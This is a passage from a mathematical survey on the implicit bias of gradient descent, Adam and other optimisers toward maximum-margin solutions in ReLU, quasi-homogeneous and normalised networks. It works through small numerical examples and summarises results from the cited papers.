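The gap can be arbitrarily large. For the inputs $(1,\delta)$ and $(-1,\delta)$, the trained network has squared norm $2/\delta$, while the smallest squared norm of any network with the same margin is $4/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, as long as the inputs are more than 120 degrees apart. At $\delta=0.01$, these are 200 and about 4.

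### An extra linear layer

The same two inputs show how the penalty changes with depth. Suppose the first-layer matrix $W$, whose rows are the $w_j$, becomes a product of two matrices with no activation function between them. The network can still compute the same functions. As in a two-layer linear network, the smallest sum of the two matrices' squared Frobenius norms is $2\lVert W\rVert_*$, where $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm. This replaces $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ in the penalty, which now favours neurons that point along few directions. The table gives the smallest squared norms for three networks that each score 1 on both inputs.

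| Function | Two layers | With an extra linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,4x_2)$ | 8 | 7.56 |
| One neuron pointing at each input | 3.88 | 5.31 |
| $\lvert x_1\rvert$ | 4 | 4.76 |

The two neurons of $|x_1|$ point in opposite directions, so its weight matrix has rank one. With the extra layer, this function has a smaller weight norm than the function whose two neurons point at the inputs.

Ongie and Willett derive the penalty for any number of extra linear layers. With a single input variable, the extra layers only raise the two-layer penalty to a power, so the fit with the smallest penalty stays the same. With more variables, that fit tends to depend on few directions of the input, but not always. They compare fits to data on two rays from a common point. With an extra linear layer, the fit with the smallest penalty has aligned neurons when the angle between the rays is $0.55\pi$, but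 at $0.52\pi$ a fit without alignment has a smaller penalty. They analyse minimisers of the weight norm, not the solutions gradient descent reaches.

### When a KKT point is locally optimal

For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, it was enough that every hidden unit had nonzero incoming weights. In ReLU networks, that condition no longer guarantees even a local optimum. Vardi and colleagues take the four inputs $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$, all labelled $+1$, and start with four neurons of equal size, one in the direction of each input. The neurons grow without changing direction, and the limit has squared norm 8.

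Turning each neuron slightly towards a neighbouring input keeps all the scores at 1. If weights of $(0,1)$ become $(0.1,0.9)$, for example, and the other neurons turn by the same amount, the squared norm falls to 7.28. If the neurons keep turning until they point along the diagonals, each contributes equally to the scores of two inputs. Balancing each neuron's input and output weights then reduces the squared norm to 5.66, the global minimum.

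The first step changes only the first layer, whereas in linear networks any improvement on a KKT point must change at least two layers at once.

The problem here is that each input is perpendicular to two of the neurons and so lies exactly at their bends. Vardi and colleagues therefore require every hidden neuron to receive a nonzero input on every training example at the KKT point. Under this condition, they prove that the limit of gradient flow in a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights is a local optimum. Small enough changes to the weights then leave each neuron active on the same training inputs. Within that neighbourhood the scores are linear in the vectors $u_j=v_jw_j$, and minimising $\sum_j\lVert u_j\rVert$ is a convex problem, so its KKT points are optimal. The idle neuron fails the condition because its weights are zero in the limit.

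The optimum need not be global. One example adds a third input, $(0,-1)$ with label $+1$, to the pair $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, and starts one neuron pointing straight up and the other straight down. The upper neuron fits the first two inputs, the lower one fits the third, and the limit has squared norm 10. A better network, with squared norm 5.14, uses one neuron for $(1,\tfrac14)$ and the other for the remaining two inputs. Reaching it requires turning the lower neuron until it is active on $(-1,\tfrac14)$, which a small change cannot do.

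### Leaky ReLU networks on symmetric data

A leaky ReLU unit computes $\max(z,\alpha z)$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so its slope is never zero. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) found that such networks reach the global optimum, which is a linear predictor, when the data are linearly separable and symmetric. Symmetric means that for every example $(x,y)$ the set also contains $(-x,-y)$.

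A short calculation explains why a linear predictor is optimal. For any $z$,

$$\max(z,\alpha z)-\max(-z,-\alpha z)=(1+\alpha)z .$$

The average of a network's scores on $x$ and $-x$ is therefore $y\,\beta\cdot x$, with $\beta=\tfrac{1+\alpha}2\sum_jv_jw_j$. If all the scores are at least 1, the linear predictor $\beta$ also scores at least 1 on every example, and its length is at most $\tfrac{1+\alpha}2\sum_j|v_j|\lVert w_j\rVert$. The squared weight norm is thus at least $4\lVert\hat\beta\rVert/(1+\alpha)$, where $\hat\beta$ is the hard-margin support vector machine. Two neurons that point along $\hat\beta$ and $-\hat\beta$, with output weights of opposite sign, can compute $\hat\beta\cdot x$ and attain this bound, and no network that computes a different function does. On symmetric data, the same predictor therefore has the largest parameter-space margin and the largest $\ell_2$ margin.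 If the training set is $(1,2)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,-2)$ with label $-1$, that predictor is $(0.2,0.4)$.

For symmetric data, Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow from small initial weights reaches the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability at least $1-2^{-(m-1)}$ for a network of $m$ neurons. This is the probability that $m$ random signs are not all the same, and a linear function needs output weights of both signs. Early in training, while all the outputs are near zero, the two examples of a symmetric pair together push $w_j$ along $y\,x$ with the same strength, whichever of them the neuron is active on. All neurons with positive output weights therefore turn towards one direction, and the others towards its opposite. The result holds for any width of at least two neurons, whereas Ji and Telgarsky's finite-width version of Chizat and Bach's theorem needs exponentially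 many.

The result is fragile, since Lyu and colleagues show that adding three suitably chosen points to the data can make gradient flow converge to a linear predictor with a smaller margin than the network could achieve. Without symmetry, a linear predictor can also need a much larger norm than other solutions. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the two inputs $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, computing the linear predictor $(0,4)$ needs a squared norm of 14.5. A single neuron that agrees with it on the data needs 8, and two neurons whose weights each point more towards a different input together need 4.25.

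### Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal inputs

Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied orthogonally separable data, in which examples with the same label have a positive inner product and examples with different labels have a zero or negative one. They found that gradient flow on such data trains a plain ReLU network of any width to combine two maximum-margin classifiers, one for the positive examples alone and one for the negative examples alone.

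When random inputs have many more coordinates than there are examples, they are nearly orthogonal, meaning their inner products are small compared with their squared lengths. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) analyses leaky ReLU networks on such data, with fixed output weights and a trained first layer. In this setting, gradient flow approaches a KKT point that is a global optimum of the parameter-space problem. At that point, the first-layer matrix has rank at most two, and the decision boundary is linear and close to the maximum-margin one.

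Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-Layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, study gradient descent with a finite step size on nearly orthogonal data. They track the first layer's stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, which is 1 when all the neurons lie along a single line. The stable rank converges to 1 for leaky ReLU networks and stays below a constant for ReLU networks.

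Kou and colleagues also prove that all the training points end up with the same normalised margin. For exactly orthogonal inputs and plain ReLU units, this follows from the KKT equation. Each $w_j$ is a combination of the support vectors, so any other example would be perpendicular to every neuron and score 0, which violates its constraint. Every example is therefore a support vector, with a score of exactly 1. Convergence to such KKT points can also produce two-layer ReLU networks that small changes to the input can fool.

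## Networks with biases, residual connections or normalisation

The general theorem on margins in weight space requires a homogeneous network, and a single extra weight can break that condition. Take a ReLU network with one hidden unit and a bias in each layer:

$$f(x)=v\max(0,\,a\cdot x+b_1)+b_2 .$$

Multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the first term by $c^2$ but $b_2$ only by $c$, so the output does not scale by a fixed power of $c$. Suppose that on some input the first term is 3 and $b_2=-2$, so the output is 1. Doubling all the weights gives $12-4=8$, but halving them gives $0.75-1=-0.25$, which changes the predicted label, so the direction of the weight vector no longer determines the classifier.

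The output does scale if we multiply $b_2$ by $c^2$ and the other weights by $c$. This idea is the basis of the theory that Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) present in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is quasi-homogeneous if each weight $\theta_i$ has a fixed rate $\lambda_i\ge0$, not all zero, such that for every $s>0$

$$f\big(x;\,s^{\lambda_1}\theta_1,\dots,s^{\lambda_m}\theta_m\big)=s\,f(x;\theta).$$

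In a homogeneous network of order $L$, every rate is $1/L$. In the network above, $b_2$ has rate 1 and all the other weights have rate $1/2$.

| Network | Highest-rate weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ ReLU layers, all with biases | output bias: $1$ | biases of layer $l$: $l/L$; weights: $1/L$ |
| Two layers, with a skip connection past the first layer's weights | output weights: $1$ | first layer: $0$ |
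| Normalised last hidden layer | last layer's weights and bias: $1$ | earlier layers: $0$ |

The last row includes ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with skip connections and batch normalisation. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread over a batch of examples. Multiplying the weights that feed such a unit by a positive number doesn't change its normalised output, so their rate is 0.

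### Only the highest-rate weights count

Kunin and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow on the exponential loss, a suitably rescaled limit of the weights is a KKT point of

$$\min_\theta\sum_{i:\,\lambda_i=\lambda_{\max}}\theta_i^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_k f(x_k;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every } k .$$

In ResNet-18, only the last layer's weights and bias appear in the sum. The other weights still affect the scores, but the sum does not penalise their size.

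As in the homogeneous theorem, the total loss must at some time fall below 1. The other two assumptions concern the normalised weights, obtained by multiplying each $\theta_i$ by $s^{\lambda_i}$, with $s$ chosen so that the rescaled weights satisfy $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i^2=1$. These weights must converge, and the network must be unable to separate the data when the highest-rate weights are negligible after normalisation. The second of these assumptions, which Kunin and colleagues call conditional separability, always holds in homogeneous networks and in networks with batch normalisation on the last hidden layer. In a fully connected network with biases, it depends on the data.

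A short calculation explains the lopsided penalty. Suppose that the weights eventually grow as $\theta_i=s^{\lambda_i}u_i$, with $u$ fixed and $s$ increasing. Weight $i$ must then move at a speed proportional to $\lambda_is^{\lambda_i}u_i$. By the definition of the rates, the gradient of a score with respect to $\theta_i$ is $s^{1-\lambda_i}$ times its value at $u$. Equating the two and choosing the overall factor gives, for some $\mu_k\ge0$,

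$$\sum_k\mu_k\,\frac{\partial q_k}{\partial\theta_i}(u)=\lambda_i\,s^{-2(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_i)}\,u_i .$$

For the highest-rate weights, the right-hand side is $\lambda_{\max}u_i$, as in the KKT conditions for a penalty on $u_i^2$. For all other weights it tends to 0 as $s$ grows, which is the condition for an unpenalised variable.

The rates of a network need not be unique. The output $\theta_1\theta_2^2x$ has the required scaling for any rates $1-2\xi$ and $\xi$ with $0\le\xi\le\frac12$, and the value of $\xi$ determines which weights are penalised. Conditional separability holds only if the rates are equal, because either weight can be as small as we like if the other is large enough. Kunin and colleagues prove in general that all rates compatible with their assumptions lead to the same KKT points.

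### A diagonal network with unequal depths

Let the first coordinate of a linear predictor be a product of two weights and the second a single weight:

$$\beta_1=v_1v_2,\qquad \beta_2=u .$$

The rates are $1/2$ for $v_1$ and $v_2$ and 1 for $u$, so the penalty is $u^2$ alone. Add the point $(-1,8)$ with label $+1$ to the usual training point $(1,2)$. If $u=0$, the two scores are $\beta_1$ and $-\beta_1$, which cannot both be positive, so the highest-rate weight is necessary. (Lopsided weights, such as $v_1=1$ and $v_2=0$ with a tiny $u$, also separate the data and so violate the condition as stated. Gradient flow does not approach them, because it conserves $v_1^2-v_2^2$.)

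The constraints are $\beta_1+2u\ge1$ and $-\beta_1+8u\ge1$. Adding them gives $10u\ge2$, so the smallest possible $u$ is 0.2, which forces $\beta=(0.6,0.2)$. The maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor is still $(0.2,0.4)$, because it gives the new training point a score of 3, above the required 1. The network's boundary is 1.58 from the nearest training point, compared with 2.24 for the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor. The network's output on the input $(1,-0.7)$ is 0.46 instead of $-0.08$, so it labels the input positive instead of negative. If all three weights start at 0.1, the label turns positive when the loss is about $3\times10^{-8}$.

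The theorem does not cover the running example, whose only training point is $(1,2)$. The network can separate this point with $u=0$, for instance with $\beta=(1,0)$, so it does not need the highest-rate weight. The smallest possible penalty is then 0, and the penalty places no limit on $v_1$ and $v_2$.

For such data, Kunin and colleagues conjecture a cascade in which training discards the weights with the highest rate if the others suffice, then applies the same rule to the weights with the next-highest rate, and so on until it reaches a group that the data require. The penalty would then apply to that group. Here the cascade discards $u$ and minimises $v_1^2+v_2^2$ subject to $v_1v_2\ge1$, which gives $\beta=(1,0)$.

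The exact solution agrees. Let $T$ be the integral of $e^{-q}$ over time, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ start at the same value $v_0$. Then

$$\beta_1=v_0^2\,e^{2T},\qquad \beta_2=u_0+2T .$$

The second coordinate grows without bound, but the first grows exponentially in $T$ and eventually becomes much larger. If all the weights start at 0.1, the predictor, scaled to a score of 1, is $(0.40,0.30)$ at a loss of $10^{-10}$ and $(0.91,0.04)$ at a loss of $10^{-100}$. With two weights for each coordinate, the limit would be $(0,0.5)$ instead of $(1,0)$.

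For a deep ReLU network with biases, the cascade would discard the output bias first, then the biases of the last hidden layer, and so on back towards the input. If the data permit every step, only the weights and the first layer's biases remain, which form a homogeneous network.

### Sums of networks of different depth

The conjecture resembles an earlier one by Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019) in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*. They study a sum of homogeneous networks of different orders that share no weights. They prove that, as a bound on the norm of the weights grows, the weights that minimise the loss within that bound use the shallowest network as little as possible, and discard it if the others can fit the data. They conjecture that the same then happens to the next-shallowest network.

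This follows from how the norm needed to raise a score depends on depth. Raising the scores of a network of order $L$ from 1 to $q$ multiplies its squared weight norm by $q^{2/L}$. At $q=1000$, the factor is a million for one layer and 100 for three, so the deeper network needs a much smaller increase in norm to produce a large score. Nacson and colleagues point out that the usual difficulty of training deeper networks would suggest the opposite. Their theorem describes the lowest loss at a given norm, so it does not establish what gradient descent finds.

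The same argument gives a support vector machine with an unpenalised intercept, whereas appending a constant to the inputs would penalise the intercept. Nacson and colleagues use the output $\beta\cdot x+b^2$, in which the intercept has order 2 and $\beta$ has order 1, so only $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ remains in the limiting penalty. This intercept cannot be negative, but replacing $b^2$ with a difference of two squares would remove that restriction.

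### Robustness lost to unequal depths

Kunin and colleagues tested how much the lopsided penalty can reduce robustness. Their data fill two balls of radius $r$ in three dimensions, one for each class, centred at $\mu=(0.87,0.43,0.25)$ and $-\mu$. They define the robustness of a linear classifier as the distance from its boundary to the balls. One model has a single weight per coordinate. The other uses a product of 1, 5 and 10 weights for the first, second and third coordinates, which have rates 1, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

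The first model converges to the direction of $\mu$, with robustness $1-r$. The second minimises the size of the first coordinate alone. Let $\rho=0.5$ be the length of $\mu$ without its first coordinate. For $r>\rho$ the second model's robustness is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\rho^2}{r^2}}\;\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\sqrt{r^2-\rho^2}\Big).$$

| Radius $r$ | One weight per coordinate | Depths 1, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
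| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| towards 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Smaller balls eventually make the second model less robust, even though they should make the task easier. Just above $r=0.5$, the last two coordinates are almost enough to separate the classes. The penalty therefore shrinks the first coordinate until the boundary nearly touches both balls.

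To check the formulas, Kunin and colleagues simulated gradient flow for 100 radii, with 10,000 points sampled from the surfaces of the balls and all weights starting at 1. The first coordinate and the robustness of the second model both collapsed as $r$ fell to 0.5. Below 0.5 the second coordinate began to shrink, while robustness recovered and then collapsed again at $r=0.25$. The second collapse fits the conjectured cascade.

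The example exaggerates the effect, since no practical classifier gives one input coordinate a single weight and another a product of ten weights. The first model is also a favourable baseline. Kunin and colleagues note that deeper models with equal depths can lose robustness too, because they are biased towards sparse predictors.

### Normalisation and neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a pattern called neural collapse in classifiers trained well past perfect training accuracy. The last hidden layer's outputs, called features, converge to a single vector for each class. These class vectors form the corners of a regular simplex centred at the origin (an equilateral triangle for three classes). The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's feature vector, and the network assigns a new input to the class whose feature vector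 is nearest to the input's features.

Kunin and colleagues derive this pattern from the lopsided penalty. Their network has $C$ classes and applies layer normalisation to the last hidden layer, which here makes the entries of each feature vector sum to 0 and gives the vector length 1. The penalty covers only the last layer, so the earlier layers can change the features without increasing it. They assume that the earlier layers can produce any normalised features for the training inputs, that every class occurs in the data, and that there are at least as many features as classes.

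The best feature vector for a class points from the nearest mixture of the other classes' weight vectors towards the class's own weight vector, and the margin is the distance between that mixture and that weight vector. The problem is then to place $C$ weight vectors with the smallest total squared length so that each is at least 1 from every mixture of the others. The solution is a regular simplex centred at the origin. With three classes, the weight vectors have length $2/3$ and are 120 degrees apart. The correct class scores $2/3$ on each training example and the other two score $-1/3$.

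This describes the global optimum, while gradient flow is only guaranteed to reach a KKT point, which may not show neural collapse. The assumption about the earlier layers is also very strong. It makes the largest margin independent of how the labels are assigned to the inputs, as long as every class occurs, so the margin is the same size for correct labels as for random ones.

### Batch normalisation in a linear model

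For a linear model, theorists can say more about where training ends. If the inputs average to zero, a linear model with batch normalisation computes

$$f(x)=g\,\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(w\cdot x_i)^2}},$$

where $w$ and the scale $g$ are both trainable. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, prove that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to a predictor that gives all training points the same margin. They assume that such a predictor exists, which is typical when there are at least as many coordinates as examples. They also need $g$ to start at 1, small starting weights $w$ and a small step size.

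The rates explain this result. The scale $g$ has rate 1 and $w$ has rate 0, so the penalty is $g^2$. The smallest of several positive numbers is at most their root mean square, with equality only if they are all equal, so the smallest score is at most $g$ and equals $g$ only if all the margins are equal. The uniform margin, which Cao and colleagues contrast with the maximum $\ell_2$ margin, is therefore the maximum margin relative to $g$.

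Adding the opposite points $(-1,-2)$ and $(1,-8)$ with label $-1$ makes the inputs of the two-point example average to zero. Equal margins require $\beta_1+2\beta_2=-\beta_1+8\beta_2$, so the predictor is a multiple of $(0.6,0.2)$, the direction that unequal depths also produced. Batch normalisation therefore changes the new input's predicted label from negative to positive.

Convergence is also much faster than the $1/\log t$ rate of plain logistic regression. The mean squared difference between the margins shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-c(\log t)^2}$ for some $c>0$, which is faster than any power of $1/t$.

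Cao and colleagues extend the result to a linear convolutional network with a single filter, in which every patch of every training input ends up with the same margin. They construct two learning problems in which the uniform-margin classifier has better test accuracy than the maximum-margin one. Both problems are artificial, so they don't show that a uniform margin usually helps.

### Weight normalisation

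Weight normalisation splits each neuron's weight vector into a length and a direction, and trains them as separate parameters. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets* (Morwani and Ramaswamy, 2020) compares the standard form, $w_j=g_jv_j/\lVert v_j\rVert$, with an exponential form that replaces $g_j$ with $e^{a_j}$. With the exponential form, gradient flow moves the weights as if each neuron's learning rate were $\lVert w_j\rVert^2$. The standard form has this rate only for changes of direction, and a rate of 1 for changes of length.

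In the limit, neurons that keep growing under the standard form have weight vectors with lengths proportional to the size of their gradients, as they do without normalisation. Under the exponential form, the lengths are inversely proportional to the size of the gradients. This balance is unstable because a neuron that becomes larger than the others grows faster still, so the exponential form tends to leave few large neurons. In an experiment on the XOR problem, which needs at least four hidden neurons in the network tested, the exponential form used four of 20 neurons and the unnormalised network used all 20.

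The running example shows the same instability. If both coordinates of $\beta$ are positive and trained in the exponential form, their reciprocals fall at the rates $e^{-q}$ and $2e^{-q}$. If $\beta$ starts at $(1,1)$, the second reciprocal reaches zero first and $\beta$ converges to the direction of $(0,0.5)$. If it starts at $(3,1)$, the first reciprocal reaches zero first and $\beta$ converges to the direction of $(1,0)$.

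In fully connected linear networks, both forms still lead to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor for almost all separable data. To show this, Morwani and Ramaswamy assume that the loss tends to 0, that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin, and that each example's share of the loss converges.

### Nearly homogeneous networks

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* takes a different approach from the theory of rates. It keeps the ordinary scaling of all weights by one number and bounds the error. A network is nearly homogeneous of order $M$ if $\theta\cdot\nabla f$ differs from $Mf$ by at most a polynomial of degree $M-1$ in $\lVert\theta\rVert$, with similar bounds on the output and its gradient. Large weights then make the network behave like its leading part,

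$$f_H(x;\theta)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{f(x;r\theta)}{r^M}.$$

For the two-layer network with biases, $M=2$ and $f_H$ is the same network without its output bias. In networks with skip connections, the leading part is the path through all the layers. ResNets without batch normalisation and networks with smooth activations such as GELU qualify, but networks with normalisation layers or softmax attention do not.

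Gradient flow then converges in direction to a KKT point of the usual parameter-space problem, with $f_H$ in place of $f$. The loss must first fall below a threshold that shrinks as the weights grow, which implies that $f_H$ alone must fit the training data. The network's gradient must also be continuous, which excludes plain ReLU units. Without a continuous gradient, the theorem gives only convergence in direction.

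The two theories therefore cover different cases. In the diagonal network with unequal depths, $f_H$ is $v_1v_2x_1$. Its scores for $(1,2)$ and $(-1,8)$ have opposite signs, so it cannot give both points a positive score, and only the theory of rates applies to that pair. For the single point $(1,2)$, $f_H$ gives a positive score, and the loss condition holds once the training score exceeds $2\lVert\theta\rVert$. With all weights starting at 0.1, this happens at a loss of about 0.018. The only KKT points have $u=0$ and $v_1=v_2=\pm1$, which proves the conjectured limit $(1,0)$ for this example.

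Skip connections show a similar division. On the input 1, a two-layer network with a skip connection computes $w_2(1+w_1)$ when its unit is active. Gradient flow makes both weights grow without bound. Since $w_1$ has rate 0, normalisation does not rescale it, so the normalised weights diverge and the theorem of Kunin and colleagues does not apply. Kunin and colleagues expect the normalised weights to converge when the skip connection matters for the classification. If $w_1$ diverges, the skip connection's contribution becomes negligible relative to the leading part $w_2w_1$.

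The nearly homogeneous results also hold for gradient descent with any step size $\eta$, if the network is twice differentiable and the loss first falls below a threshold of order $1/\eta$. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (2024) had already shown that the margin improves under large steps in smooth networks that are nearly homogeneous of order 1. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) uses a separate geometric argument to prove convergence for a small model with a ReLU kink, and identifies obstructions to convergence from some starting weights at which the unit is active.

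## Training with Adam, Muon and other optimisers

The results so far concern gradient descent, which measures steps by their Euclidean length and so leads to a Euclidean norm on the weights. Developers train most large language models with Adam, one of its variants, or Muon. These optimisers measure steps differently, so they lead to other norms and sometimes to no fixed norm.

### Steepest descent in other norms

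Steepest descent in a norm $N$ takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of the same size in $N$. In the Euclidean norm, this is gradient descent. In the $\ell_1$ norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a step by its largest absolute entry, it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient entry.

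For the training point $(1,2)$ with label $+1$, the gradient with respect to $\beta$ is always a negative multiple of $(1,2)$. Gradient descent therefore adds multiples of $(1,2)$ to the predictor, coordinate descent adds multiples of $(0,1)$, and sign descent adds multiples of $(1,1)$. The table gives the limits, scaled so that the training point has a score of 1.

| Optimiser | Norm | Limit for a single layer | Output on $(1,-0.7)$ |
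|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | $(0.2,\,0.4)$ | $-0.08$ |
| Coordinate descent | $\ell_1$ | $(0,\,0.5)$ | $-0.35$ |
| Sign descent | $\ell_\infty$ | $(1/3,\,1/3)$ | $0.10$ |

Gradient descent needed a two-layer diagonal network to reach $(0,0.5)$ and a two-layer convolutional network to reach $(1/3,1/3)$.

These limits agree with the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues that steepest descent in a given norm, applied to a linear model, reaches the largest margin in that norm. The best-known example is AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers and amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss with one coordinate per weak classifier. The theorem has to limit the step size, because coordinate descent that lowers the loss as far as possible at every step can take infinitely large steps and miss the largest $\ell_1$ margin. The exponential tail also matters, because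 on the squared loss, steepest descent in a general norm can miss the minimum-norm fit even with infinitesimal steps. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) extends the linear theorem to training on worst-case perturbations of the inputs.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended the theorem to homogeneous networks, with KKT points in place of global optima. Their argument that the margin grows is shorter than the one for gradient flow. Let $N_*$ be the dual norm of $N$, the largest value of $z\cdot u$ over vectors $u$ with $N(u)=1$. Under steepest flow the weights move at speed $\nu=N(dw/dt)=N_*(\nabla J)$, and the loss falls at rate $\nu^2$. Homogeneity and the definition of the dual norm give

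$$L\,J\log\tfrac1J\;\le\;-w\cdot\nabla J\;\le\;N(w)\,\nu ,$$

so that, once $J<1$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1J=\frac{\nu^2}{J\log\frac1J}\;\ge\;\frac{L\,\nu}{N(w)}\;\ge\;L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log N(w).$$

The smoothed margin $\log(1/J)/N(w)^L$ therefore never falls. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that every limit point of the weight directions is the direction of a KKT point for the norm $N$. They do not prove that the direction converges.

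For sign descent, the KKT conditions require all weights that still have a first-order effect on the support vectors' scores to share the maximum magnitude. Coordinate descent does nearly the opposite, concentrating on a few weights.

### Adam's step

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of its squared gradient. With the usual settings, a step is

$$m\leftarrow0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

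The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

On the first step, $\hat m=g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}=|g|$, so Adam without $\epsilon$ takes a sign-descent step. In the running example the two gradient entries always have the ratio $1:2$. The factor of 2 cancels in $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$, so every later step is also a multiple of $(1,1)$, and the limit is $(1/3,1/3)$. With more data, $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ stays close to the sign of the gradient only if the gradient changes little during the roughly 1,000 steps that $v$ averages over.

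Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam without $\epsilon$ reaches the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin in linear classification if the learning rate decays to zero but its sum diverges. For learning rates proportional to $t^{-a}$ with $a<1$, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like a power of $t$, compared with $1/\log t$ for gradient descent with a fixed step size. Their best guarantee is a gap of about $t^{-1/3}$, at $a=2/3$. Gronich and Vardi extended the $\ell_\infty$ result to smooth homogeneous networks of degree $L$, for learning rates that decay faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. They showed that if the weights converge in direction with a positive margin, the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the $\ell_\infty$ maximum-margin problem.

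### Three ranges of learning rates

Common schedules keep the learning rate constant or let it decay more slowly than that. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analysed learning rates proportional to $t^{\alpha}$ for all $\alpha>-1$, again without $\epsilon$. They found two thresholds, both of which depend on the order $L$ of the network:

| Order $L$ | $\ell_\infty$ bias if $\alpha$ is below $\frac1L-1$ | No single margin if $\alpha$ is above $\frac1L-\frac12$ |
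|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | $0.5$ |
| 2 | $-0.5$ | $0$ |
| 3 | $-0.67$ | $-0.17$ |
| 10 | $-0.9$ | $-0.4$ |

A constant learning rate ($\alpha=0$) thus lies above the second threshold for every $L>2$. Between the thresholds, Gronich and Vardi prove an $\ell_\infty$ bias, but only if the gradient converges to a direction with no zero entries. Whether the bias holds there without this condition is open.

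A rough calculation explains both thresholds. If every weight moved at the speed of sign descent, the weights would grow like $t^{\alpha+1}$ and the scores like $t^{L(\alpha+1)}$. The change in a score per step tends to zero only if $L(\alpha+1)<1$, i.e. $\alpha<\frac1L-1$. Adam's two moving averages then track the gradient, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

With a larger $\alpha$, sign descent would shrink the gradient faster than $v$ can forget old gradients. Since $\sqrt v$ can shrink only by a factor of $\sqrt{0.999}$ per step, a gradient that fell faster would soon make the steps negligible. The loss therefore settles into the same exponential decay as $\sqrt v$. Writing $c=-\ln0.999\approx0.001$,

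$$\log\frac1J\approx\frac c2\,t ,$$

and the learning rate does not affect the leading term. At this pace the loss takes about 92,000 steps to fall from 1 to $10^{-20}$. The scores then grow in proportion to $t$ and the weights like $t^{1/L}$, so the ratio $|\hat m|/\sqrt{\hat v}$ must shrink like $t^{-\zeta}$ with $\zeta=\alpha-(\frac1L-1)$.

Multiplying the average $v_j$ for weight $j$ by $e^{ct}$ cancels its exponential decay. The product $e^{ct}v_j$ grows only through new squared gradients, at a relative rate of order $t^{-2\zeta}$. If $\zeta>\frac12$, or equivalently $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$, the total relative growth is finite and $e^{ct}v_j$ converges to a finite number $\omega_j$. Gradients from early in training keep a permanent share in $\omega_j$ because later squared gradients shrink slightly faster than the contribution of earlier ones to $v$ decays.

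From then on, Adam is gradient descent with momentum and a frozen relative learning rate $\omega_j^{-1/2}$ for each weight. Gronich and Vardi prove that every limit point of the weight directions is the direction of a KKT point of

$$\min_w\ \sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\;w_j^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_if(x_i;w)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

They assume that the loss tends to 0 and the margin stays bounded away from 0. The penalty has the same form as the one for fixed per-coordinate learning rates, but here the training run determines the rates.

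They also prove that no penalty that is the same for every run can replace this one. For a linear network with one unit in each hidden layer, the only locally Lipschitz function of the weights that describes the limit of every run in this way is a constant, which favours no weights over others. For deep linear networks of any width, they prove the same for convex penalties, which include every squared norm.

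Their proof uses two training points. In the coordinates of the running example, these can be $(1,2)$ and $(0,M)$, both with label $+1$ and with $M$ large. With three layers, the network computes $b_1b_2\,(u\cdot x)$. At the start, the point $(0,M)$ can produce a large gradient on $u_2$. Its score soon becomes so high that its gradient is negligible, and only $(1,2)$ remains a support vector. But the early gradient has raised $\omega_2$, so $u_2$ keeps a low learning rate. The predictor converges to the direction $(1,k)$, and every $k$ between 0 and 1 can be reached with some choice of $M$ and starting weights. The same $M$ can give both $k=0.25$ and $k=0.75$. A new input $(1,-2)$ then gets a positive label for $k=0.25$ and a negative label for $k=0.75$, although the two runs differ only in their starting weights.

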